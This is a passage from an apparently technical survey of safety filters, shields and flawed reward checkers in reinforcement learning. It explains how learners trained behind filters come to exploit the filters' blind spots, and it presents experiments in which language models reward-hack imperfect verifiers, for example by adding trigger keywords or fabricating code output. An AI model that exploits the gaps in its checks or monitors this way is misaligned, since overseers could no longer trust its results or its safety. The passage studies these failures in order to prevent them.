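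*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of training a controller to balance an inverted pendulum. In one, the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable proposal, both on the machine and in the training data. In the other, the data kept the unrecoverable proposal with a large penalty, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end. After a million training steps, each controller was tested from 1,000 starting positions. Controllers trained on replaced actions made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 runs, while those trained on penalised proposals made none. The result was the same with an on-policy and an off-policy algorithm, and when random safe actions replaced the fallback's.

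Gadipudi and colleagues had more success with executed actions by using implicit Q-learning, which evaluates only the actions in the data and trains the policy to imitate the better ones. This reduced the collision rate without the filter from 98.3% to 8.0%. SAC probably did worse because it looks for actions that the critic rates highly, including unsafe ones whose true consequences never appear in the data.

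Action masking avoids the choice, because the agent picks from a list of allowed actions and the system always executes its pick. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, note that masking needs an algorithm that accepts such a list, while replacement works with any algorithm but can bias what it learns. They tested masking in a small grid world where an agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. The masked agents earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. The unmasked agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The Snake results show that a masked agent may still choose badly once the list is removed.

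### Penalties and safe starting states

To discourage unsafe proposals, designers can penalize the learner for each correction. A common penalty is w‖a − φ(s, a)‖², where w is a weight. With w = 0.01, the cleaner loses 9 points for proposing 50 and 1 point for proposing 30, so it has a reason to lower its proposal to 20. Designers can also start each training episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe path, so that the learner spends no time on situations that can't be made safe.

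Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested these changes on a simulated drone that had to follow a figure of eight. The figure extended slightly beyond the permitted area, so the drone couldn't follow it exactly without breaking a constraint. Training without a filter broke constraints in 82.8% of steps. Filtering the actions, penalising corrections and starting from safe states reduced this to 0.22%. Violations remained because the researchers had softened the constraints so that the filter could always find an answer.

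The weight of the penalty determined how much the drone depended on its filter. With a weight of 1, the average return was 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter and only 31 without it. The return was the same with or without the filter at a weight of 10, when it was 211, and about the same at a weight of 100, when it fell to about 202, probably because the policy had become too cautious. Without the filter, every policy broke constraints, even those that earned as much without it, though higher weights led to fewer violations.

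Policies trained without a filter had the opposite problem. When they were trained with no penalties, their average return was 222 when the drone flew unfiltered, but 200 when it flew with the filter. The policies kept choosing actions that would have crossed the limits, and the filter kept blocking them, which also made the flight jerky. Training with the filter reduced this jerkiness and needed fewer interactions with the environment, although each training step took about five times as long to compute.

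On a real drone, training with the filter raised the return from 264 to 316 out of 375. A policy trained with an ordinary penalty for breaking constraints instead of the filter reached 312. The filter's main advantage over the penalty was therefore safer training, with violations in 6.3% of steps instead of 14.3%.

### Copying the filter into the policy

Gadipudi and colleagues wanted a policy that could work without its filter. The filter had to account for the whole team at once, and with 20 robots the calculation took 16.9 milliseconds, a third of the time available. Each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds and needed no communication.

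To supply the missing experience, a program generated states in which robots were close to obstacles, walls or each other, and the filter provided a safe action for each. The policy then learned to imitate these actions, a process called distillation, so no robot had to enter the dangerous states. Together with implicit Q-learning, this produced policies that used only local observations and had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. If every episode had the same risk, this result would still be compatible with a collision rate of about one in 600 episodes.

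A policy trained with three robots and run on a team of 16 had collisions in 7% of episodes, compared with 100% without distillation. On real quadrotors, 17 of 18 flights finished without contact.

They also prove a limit on how far an imperfect copy can go past its safety margin. If a robot controls its velocity directly, starts safely, and never violates the barrier inequality dh/dt ≥ −αh by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. If ν is 0.1 metres per second and α is 2 per second, the robot can cross the margin by at most 5 centimetres, however long it runs. To turn the training error into a bound on the probability of a collision, they must assume that the artificial states cover those the robot will meet in use.

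This guarantee applies to one trained policy, unlike that of a filter that stays in place, so anyone who retrains the policy has to establish the bound again.

### Retraining after a takeover

In the original Simplex design, once the fallback takes over, the advanced controller stays off until a person switches it back on. Neural Simplex, designed by Phan and colleagues, retrains the advanced controller while the fallback is in control.

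While the fallback runs the machine, the neural controller keeps making proposals that the machine doesn't execute. A program simulates each proposal for one step and adds the result to the training data, with a large penalty if the proposal would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. The controller doesn't learn from the fallback's actions, because it might then imitate the fallback and lose its better performance.

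The system returns control to the retrained controller when another takeover is unlikely soon. One method is to simulate that controller for several steps and check that the filter would admit all its proposals. Another is to wait for a larger safety margin. In a test with a simulated rover moving at top speed, the fallback took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The neural controller regained control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away. A poor choice of the return distance could cause repeated switching but not a collision, because the filter still checks every proposal.

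The researchers started the rover from 10,000 random positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. They then tested the neural controller alone from 1,000 positions, ending a run if it made an unrecoverable proposal. Retraining reduced the runs that ended this way from 100 to 8 and increased the runs in which the rover reached its target from 865 to 970. Three million more steps of ordinary training helped less than this retraining did.

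They also simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. It can't remove insulin after giving too much, so its fallback turns off the pump. The researchers deliberately undertrained the neural controller. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. On its own, the controller reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

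The penalties come from the same model and specification that the filter uses, so retraining can't teach the controller to avoid a danger that both leave out.

### Policies that cooperate with their filter

If the filter will stay in place during use, a proposer that has already adapted to it can perform better than one that hasn't. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Turning Safety into Competence* with four-legged robots that competed to reach each other's touchdown line. A robot lost immediately if it fell, left the field or caused a collision.

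Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to force the robot into a failure. They then trained the robots to play behind this filter, without any penalty for corrections. They say the policies learned to "cooperate with the filter", by which they mean using tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. Feints and sudden turns appeared earlier in training than with other methods.

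In a simulated tournament, these policies won 76.5% of their games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%. They played against policies from four other safe-learning methods, each with and without the same filter added after training. Adding it raised the other methods' safety rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by no more than 7.4 points. In a version with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter reduced the strongest alternative's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. Policies trained without the filter kept proposing actions that the filter then had to correct.

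A real robot also played against a person, ten times as attacker and ten times as defender. It succeeded seven times in each role, while the next-best method succeeded five times as attacker and six as defender. Ten trials per role are too few to show that the robot's method was better.

Wu and colleagues prove that, with perfect filters, the best strategies in the filtered game are also the best safe strategies in the original game. This holds only if the opponent also plays safely. The filter in their experiments was learned, and the robots behind it still had violations in a tenth of the tournament games. The results don't show how many of these violations the filter would have allowed with any proposer, or how many occurred because the policy had adapted to the filter's errors.

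*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter and the policy at the same time. The policy's reward contains no safety term, so the policy adapts to the filter only through the filter's corrections. Because the filter is also learning, the filtered environment changes during training, a case that the theorem of Oh and colleagues doesn't cover. The filter could also forget dangers that the policy no longer encounters, so *FAITH* keeps earlier examples of unsafe and borderline situations and continues to train the filter on them.

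## When does adapting to a filter become exploiting its errors?

A learner trained behind a filter looks for the policy that earns the most reward from the actions the filter admits. Oh and colleagues proved that this search leads to the best safe policy if the filter is perfect. If the filter admits a harmful action, the same search can instead lead to a policy that uses it.

Their equation takes the maximum over every action the filter will execute, harmful or not. If the best harmful action in some state has a higher value than the best safe one, every optimal policy takes a harmful action in that state.

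### Three conditions

A learner will come to exploit its filter if:

- the filter has a blind spot in a state the learner can reach
- the harmful action earns more in the long run than any safe alternative
- the search is strong enough to find the action and learn to repeat it.

A blind spot in the filter does little damage if it yields low reward, because training steers the proposer away from it after a few accidental visits. One that yields high reward but is hard to find can go unnoticed for years, then become dangerous when someone trains the proposer for longer or replaces it with a more capable one. A safety argument that relies on the proposer's search being weak therefore doesn't carry over to the next proposer, even though carrying over was the main attraction of the split.

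A learner can exploit a filter's errors without intending to deceive. Training makes the vacuum cleaner more likely to repeat whatever came before a high reward, which is how it learns both to slow down near the stairs and to nudge the child gate open. Only nudging the gate open leads to harm, but both behaviors raise the reward and reduce the number of corrections the filter makes. Fewer corrections therefore don't show that the learner has become safer.

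### How training enlarges a small error

Suppose one in a thousand actions that a filter admits is harmful. Harmful actions earn a reward of 12 and the others earn 10. An untrained proposer that picks among the admitted actions at random does harm 0.1% of the time.

The designers now train the proposer, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. This is common in the training of language models. The policy π maximises

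E[r] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and KL(π‖π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the actions that π chooses. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best policy. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) must be zero once a constant λ keeps the probabilities summing to one:

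r(a) − β(ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(a) gives π(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β). Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory and reinforcement learning.

In the example, the harmful actions have a total weight of 0.001 × exp(12/β) and the others have 0.999 × exp(10/β). The best policy then behaves as follows:

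| Penalty strength β | Harmful share of actions | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 10.01 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 10.10 |
| 0.25 | 75% | 11.50 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 12.00 |

The filter is the same in every row, so an error rate measured on untrained proposals doesn't predict the rate after training. A test after light training doesn't predict it either, since the harmful share rises from 5% to 75% when β is halved from 0.5 to 0.25.

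The same thing happens in tasks with many steps. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the best penalised value is at most βH ln(1/p) below the best value without a penalty, where H is the number of steps left and p is the smallest probability that the starting policy gives to any available action. This gap shrinks to zero as β does, so if every safe policy earns clearly less than the best exploiting one, a weak enough penalty will make exploitation optimal.

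These results describe the best policy, which real training may not reach. A learner that tries 100 admitted actions has a 90% chance of never picking a harmful one, in which case it has no harmful action to reinforce. A learner that tries 10,000 will pick about ten harmful ones.

### When a penalty protects against errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the reward itself contains errors. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. Whether the penalty helps depends on how often extreme errors occur.

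If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are not especially rare, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward while barely departing from its starting behaviour. For example, suppose a typical output scores 10, but a bug gives one output in a million a score of 10,000. A policy that produces the faulty output 0.1% of the time doubles its average reward to about 20, although its outputs are no better than before. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006, because it behaves normally the other 99.9% of the time.

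The result is much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is also light-tailed, and is unbounded, the true value of the best policy rises without limit as β falls. They then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found scores broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched for high-scoring text and found little to exploit. Using the best result 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

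This is somewhat reassuring about those models, but the independence assumption is harder to defend. Kwa and colleagues think reward models violate it in practice. A filter's blind spot violates it whenever the harm and the extra reward have the same cause. In the cleaner's case, opening the gate lets it collect more dust and also puts the toddler at risk.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Alignment researchers made a similar argument about AI systems in general before most of this work on filters. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, describes a system that chooses the plan that best achieves its goal. If the programmers forbid that plan, the next best may be a slight variation that the ban doesn't cover.

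In the article's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. It behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider giving people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it considers cocaine, and then a new drug that isn't on any list. After they forbid it to drug people at all, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to run an advertising campaign for heroin. Each ban appears to work until the system can consider more options.

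The argument has three preconditions. The system must search for whatever meets some criterion, so that whatever favoured the blocked plan also favours neighbouring plans. The domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours. And the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second precondition, because a programmer can check every square. Chess is rich enough to meet the second but fails the third, because its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

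Arbital also cites human behaviour as evidence. When a law forbids a profitable practice, businesses often adopt a near-identical one that barely complies. The article concludes that an AI should choose from categories of plans that people have actively approved, rather than from all conceivable plans except the forbidden ones.

Commenting on the article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano largely accepted the argument but drew a different lesson from it. He thought people were unlikely ever to build systems that maximise a goal subject to ad hoc bans, because that approach "looks totally doomed". He expected reasonable researchers to explore designs that don't maximise an explicit goal, so he didn't think this problem would arise. The article's author suspected that such designs, including ones that choose actions a person would approve of, would still end up searching a rich space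 for a maximum.

A policy trained by reinforcement learning behind a filter does maximise an explicit reward subject to bans, so Christiano's reply is more a criticism of the design than a defence of it. The criticism is more serious if the bans are ad hoc. The cart's filter uses a formula that covers every acceleration, rather than a list of forbidden manoeuvres, and its domain has two variables, which makes it closer to chess than to human happiness. A rule forbidding the cleaner to touch the child gate would be ad hoc, because the cleaner could still push a toy box against the gate.

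### Where blind spots come from

The filter's model may leave out a variable. Suppose it represents the child gate as a wall, omitting the hinge. Proving more theorems about the model won't reveal the hinge, but the learner trains in the real house and can discover it there.

A rule can also fail to forbid a harm that the model represents correctly. Adding the hinge to the model doesn't help if the specification still forbids only falls and hard collisions.

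In other cases the filter has the right rule and the right model, but its lookahead is too short. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a simulation where an agent chooses between two roads and follows one for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives more reward but may let the agent slip into an unsafe state. With a shield lookahead of up to 75 steps, the trained agent took the risky road. Its average reward was 9.57 and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of at least 100 steps, the agent took the safe road, its average reward was 5.12, and no episodes were unsafe.

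In a second task, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the change was gradual. Extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps cut unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also cut average reward from 24.6 to 1.2. A filter that keeps the system in the recoverable set doesn't have this problem, because that set already accounts for the whole future.

Finally, the filter's estimate of the current state may be wrong. Suppose the cleaner's sensor reads the drop at the stairs as solid floor 5% of the time, at random. Going over the edge earns a reward of 12, the best safe action earns 10, and when the filter rejects a proposal the fallback also earns 10. Always proposing to go over the edge then earns 0.05 × 12 + 0.95 × 10 = 10.1 on average, slightly more than behaving safely, because rejection carries no penalty. A penalty of more than about 0.105 for each rejection removes the incentive.

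That remedy fails if the error is systematic. If the sensor always reads a dark carpet at the top of the stairs as solid floor, the filter never rejects the proposal and the cleaner is never penalized. Penalties for corrections discourage a learner from testing the filter at random, but not from using a blind spot it has already found.

Learned filters can make errors of this kind even when the proposer does nothing to cause them. The filter used by Wu and colleagues adjusts an unsafe proposal step by step, searching for a nearby action that a neural network rates as safe. If the network overrates an action's safety, the adjustment could stop at that action.

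### Allowing only listed actions

Arbital's recommendation amounts to an allow-list, which by default blocks every unforeseen action that a ban would leave available. In the numerical example, an action that isn't on the list has a starting probability of zero, and no amount of reward can raise it.

However, a list of permitted movements would not stop the cleaner from opening the gate, because it does so by driving forward slowly, which any reasonable list would allow. The list would have to specify which objects the cleaner may move, and the filter would need a model that predicts when they will move.

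Heck and colleagues build shields one permission at a time, which makes each shield a kind of allow-list. In a simulated drone delivery with a permitted crash risk of 20%, a reward-seeking agent could carry out 54% of its choices behind a shield that grew during operation, compared with 21% behind a shield that accepted no risk. When the permitted risk was 5%, the agent could carry out only 25% of its choices behind the growing shield. The order in which permissions are added also matters, because granting a less useful one early can use up permitted risk that a better one would have needed.

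The timing of the additions affects safety. In the earlier coin-toss example, each room has a bad exit and the specification allows an accident half the time. If the shield updates its list only between episodes, it blocks the bad exit on the first attempt and permits it in that room from the next episode. It keeps blocking the other room's bad exit, because allowing both would bring the risk to 100%. But if the shield updates during an episode, it can permit the bad exit immediately in whichever room the robot has entered. A robot that always proposes the bad exit is then certain to have an accident, even though every list the shield used was safe. Heck and colleagues prove that updating at every step can admit unsafe policies in this way.

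### Shields for a whole family of models

Designers who don't know the exact model can build a shield that is safe for every model in a family. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a single proof, completed before the system runs. In one example, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield uses a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ to calculate the minimum braking available. As the train measures its own acceleration, the bounds tighten and the shield permits more actions.

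The cart can command 2 m/s² of braking. If the method starts with θ at least 0.7 and φ at most 0.2, the cart is guaranteed 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2 m/s² of deceleration and needs at most 6.67 metres to stop from 4 m/s. If measurements raise the bound on θ to 0.9 and lower the bound on φ to 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration rises to 1.7 m/s² and the stopping distance falls to at most 4.71 metres. The proof requires that better information never turns a safe state into an unsafe one.

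Feng and colleagues also handle unknown functions, such as a track whose slope varies. If the slope's effect can change by only a limited amount per metre, measuring it at one point limits what it can be nearby. But these guarantees hold only within the family. If the train's brakes weaken as they heat up, θ isn't constant, and the proof no longer applies.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate a range for each unknown probability from samples, then compute a shield that keeps the risk within its limit for every combination of values in those ranges. They prove that every policy the shield admits is safe and that, under some further conditions, the shield allows a policy that earns as much reward as the best safe policy, or nearly as much.

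This is compatible with the proof by Heck and colleagues that no shield can guarantee a risk limit without interfering with some safe agents, because the agent here has to divide its remaining risk among the possible outcomes before it learns which one will occur. In the coin-toss example, the robot would have to assign its whole allowance to the left or right room, or split it between them, before the toss. The shield then has the information it otherwise lacks about what the robot would have done in the other room.

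In tests on versions of three simulated tasks, including the game Pacman, these shields met their safety thresholds. Shields that used a single best estimate of each probability often missed them when data were limited, even though their agents earned high rewards. The main drawback of the stricter method is that it needs a lot of data. With few samples the shields were very cautious, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were too wide to build a shield. Samples alone also can't rule out an event that has never occurred, so the designers have to supply a list of the possible transitions, or a minimum probability for any transition that exists. An error in either can make the shield miss a possible event.

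Brorholt and colleagues let the shield learn its probabilities while the agent trains. In most of their five tasks, this led to about as many safety violations as a shield with the true probabilities. But in a simulation of aircraft avoiding collisions, 8.3% of the trained agent's episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.3% for an agent trained without a shield. The agent had influenced its own filter by seeking reward. It visited profitable states more often, so the shield had more data about them and narrower ranges for their risks. Those states therefore looked safer than less familiar ones that might have been better.

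The shield also needs data about actions it would normally block. So in these experiments, the agent ignored the shield on 5% of training steps and chose at random from all actions. This is less risky in a simulation than on a real machine.

### Repairing the specification

A shield built for a family of models doesn't cover environments outside that family. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, rewrite the specification when this happens. In one of their examples, a mine pump must run after the water gets high and must stay off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other.

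A monitor detects events that break a stated assumption. When one occurs, the system pauses the agent and a program weakens the assumption to allow the event. A second program checks whether the rules can still all be met. If they can't, the first program weakens a rule as well, and the system computes a new shield. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when the water is high and there is no methane.

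The researchers trained agents in a mine where the assumption held, then tested them in one where it could fail. Agents with a fixed shield complied with the repaired rules in every training run but in no test run. Agents with the repairing shield complied in every training and test run, and earned nearly as much reward. In the video game Seaquest, the researchers broke one of the shield's assumptions by making a submarine's oxygen run out faster. The repairing shield dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers but never let the oxygen run out, while the fixed shield failed.

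In both cases, someone had to decide which rule mattered more. Dropping the methane rule would also have resolved the contradiction in the mine, but it could have caused an explosion.

Repair also starts only after something violates an assumption the designers wrote down. The cleaner violates none when it opens the child gate, so the monitor would raise no alarm. A person would have to notice the open gate and trace it to the cleaner.

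### Whether repair can keep up with a learner

Suppose someone does notice each exploit, and each repair removes 90% of the harmful actions that the filter still admits. In the numerical example, three repairs cut their share from one in a thousand to one in a million. Before the repairs, the best policy chose harmful actions half the time when the penalty β was 0.29. Halving β to 0.145 cancels out all three repairs and brings the policy back to that rate, as long as the remaining harmful actions still yield 12.

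Repairing the filter is more likely to work when the harmful actions it still misses earn less reward than the safe ones, because training then discourages them, however weak the penalty. Repair can also work in a domain small enough to eliminate every blind spot, or when each repair blocks a whole class of harm instead of a single case.

Brorholt and colleagues varied how often their shield updated its estimates and found no setting that worked best in every task. Near the gravity well, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000 reduced unsafe episodes from 8.2% to none, but the agent's average reward fell from 12.9 to −2.3. In a task where the agent had to get past a predator, the same change raised unsafe episodes from 4.0% to 9.7%. Each update changes the filtered environment, so the agent has to adapt again.

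The repair experiments also posed an easier problem than a capable learner would. In the mine and in Seaquest, the researchers made one specific change to the environment, which broke an assumption that the monitor was already checking. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial settings to future work. A learner that continued training would keep searching for whatever the repaired shield allows, including harms that no stated assumption covers.

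## What have experiments shown about models trained against flawed checkers?

Researchers have measured this kind of search most closely in language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer and rewards the model if the answer passes. The checker might compare the final number in a maths problem with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. Many of the experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of four pass, they get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, so training makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all four pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

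A checker rewards outputs that pass, whereas a filter only blocks outputs that fail. A wrong answer that gets past a checker always receives the full reward, while a harmful action that gets past a filter receives whatever reward the task gives it, which may be very little. A filter also normally stays in place while the system is in use, but a checker often runs only during training, so nothing stops the same wrong answer from reaching a user later.

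However, a wrong answer can't get a higher reward than a right one, whereas harmful actions in the earlier numerical example got higher rewards than safe ones. Right answers and wrong answers that pass both get a reward of 1, so the formula for the best policy multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model starts with 20% right answers, 2% wrong answers that pass and 78% that fail. With a very weak penalty, the best policy gives about 91% right answers and 9% wrong ones, which keeps the starting ratio of ten to one. Real training can shift this ratio in either direction, because it takes small steps and each step also affects the model's answers to other questions.

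The way a learner finds and repeats the errors of a fixed check carries over to filters. A wrong answer that the checker accepts corresponds to an unsafe proposal that the filter allows, and a right answer that the checker rejects corresponds to a safe proposal that the filter blocks.

### Random and systematic errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a checker's error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on some feature of the answer, such as its format. A model can learn to produce or avoid such a feature, but random errors involve no such feature for it to learn.

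Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability ρ⁺ and rejects right ones with probability ρ⁻. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

If a checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J (1 minus both error rates) is 0.7, so right answers still earn more reward on average, but by a smaller margin than with a perfect checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that training generally still works when J is positive, stalls when it is zero and makes the model worse when it is negative. In one study it cites, researchers reversed the checker's verdicts on 40% of maths questions, and a model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when the verdicts were correct. Another model collapsed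 when only 30% of verdicts were reversed. In programming experiments reported in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best score only from 0.892 to 0.869.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using an exact checker that they had deliberately corrupted. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% of questions correctly. Afterwards their scores were:

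| Checker's error | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo 3, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing keyword A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
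| Accepts anything containing keyword B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The systematic error that made the checker too strict did little damage, because the models learned to avoid the format it rejected. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese. Strictness does more harm when a model can't avoid it. If a checker rejects every answer in a subject, the model has nothing to learn from in that subject.

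Systematic errors that made the checker too lenient did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer was earning the reward by about step 50, so the models stopped improving. The two keywords led to different results because the models mostly reasoned correctly and added the word with keyword A, but wrote computer code and invented its output with keyword B.

Egashira and colleagues predict the outcome from a pattern's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the pattern would get from an exact checker. They tested about sixty phrases, rewarding one per run. When the conditional advantage was negative, common phrases tended to cause a collapse, while rare ones usually faded away before the model could exploit them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to cause a plateau.

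The checker's overall error rate was a poor guide to how well the models turned out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained against it ended up worse. Making an error less reliable helped. When keyword B earned the reward only half the time, the models no longer exploited it. The main pattern also held for a model with 32 billion parameters.

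### Seven flawed checkers and an exact one

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of flaws on a task closer to filtering. The task involved a policy gate, a program that allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and the target domain. Because these features have only 124,416 possible combinations, another program can work out exactly which ones determined each decision. A 4-billion-parameter model had to state the gate's decision and cite the features responsible.

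The true score is 2PR / (P + R), with small deductions for length and wrong decisions. Precision, P, is the share of cited features that mattered. Recall, R, is the share of a minimal sufficient set of features that the model cited. The model scored 0.731 before training. The researchers then trained it for 150 steps against an exact checker or one of seven flawed types, with these results on new gates (two scores mean two runs):

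| What the checker did | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Scored explanations exactly | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checked only the decision | 0.714 |
| Checked only that the cited features were enough to fix the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Measured recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Misread 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Misread 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misread 30% of features at random | 0.641 |
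| Confused similar features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Used an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Used a language model to read the explanations | 0.865 |

The model cited more features than it needed, which exploited the two checkers that ignored precision. Suppose three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its true score is about 0.55, but both checkers would give it full marks. The average score from the checker that tested for sufficiency was 0.940 at the end of training, but by then the true score had fallen below its starting point.

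The checker that scored only the decision caused a different problem. The model almost always got the decision right, so in 137 of the 150 training steps all its answers earned the same reward and it learned nothing.

The error rate here isn't directly comparable to the one in the arithmetic experiments, where random errors look less harmful, because the two rates measure different things. The checker here has a 15% chance of misreading each of ten features, so it makes at least one mistake in about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

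The checkers with an outdated policy or confused features did little damage because they still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measure each checker's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This was 0.504 for the checker that looked only at decisions, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the one that tested for sufficiency. For the same amount of misranking that reached training, lenient checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones, so the researchers advise erring on the strict side. A second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an uncertainty range from 1.0 to 10.5.

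The size of the damage was also uncertain. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score in all ten runs with other models and settings, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, versus about 0.22 in the original experiment.

Other language-model judges have been less reliable than the one in this experiment. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a judge that agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time with one that agreed 92% of the time. The policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while the other was still improving at the end of training. Even the stronger judge kept giving credit that the panel rejected. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which of a judge's known flaws a model later exploits, so that developers can screen judges before training.

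### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this to happen. Let p be the probability that the checker accepts an answer, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a right answer, the probability of a right answer is p(1 − q). Training raises p, but correctness falls whenever

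p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt.

A model can get fewer answers right even as the checker accepts more of them, if enough of the accepted answers are wrong. For example, if theS share of answers accepted rises from 60% to 70% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%, the share of answers that are both accepted and right falls from 42% to 35%.

Moya and colleagues also show what makes q grow. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the average directions in which training would have to change the model's parameters to make right answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers more likely. Then q grows when

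(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrong answers that are already common tend to become more common. The first term can counteract this, because it is negative when learning to prefer right answers over rejected ones also makes the model prefer right answers over accepted wrong ones. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout training when q started at 10%, rose and then fell when q started at 30%, and fell throughout when q started at 50%.

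Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can detect wrong answers that the checker accepted from the records of such a training run alone. The records contain the questions, the answers and the checker's verdicts, and all of these would be the same if every accepted answer were right. No correction based on these records can guarantee fewer accepted wrong answers without sometimes reducing the number of right answers too.

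Their remedy is to audit some accepted answers, which means finding out whether they are really right. Let g be the direction that raises acceptance fastest, and p_A the probability of the wrong answers that the audits have found. Training then changes the parameters θ according to

dθ/dt = g − λ(I − ggᵀ/‖g‖²)∇p_A.

The correction pushes the model away from the wrong answers. The factor in brackets removes the part of that push that would change how fast acceptance rises, so any probability the correction takes from accepted wrong answers must go to right ones.

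The researchers tested this on a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked at only part of each answer, and each question included a misleading hint that would pass the check. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The test was favourable because they had first taught the model both right answers and the exploit, so it had right answers to return to. The formal guarantee also requires the audits to cover every kind of accepted error the model produces.

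As a simpler remedy, Egashira and colleagues replaced the flawed checker with an exact one on some steps. Using the exact checker on one step in ten prevented most of the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the keyword and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

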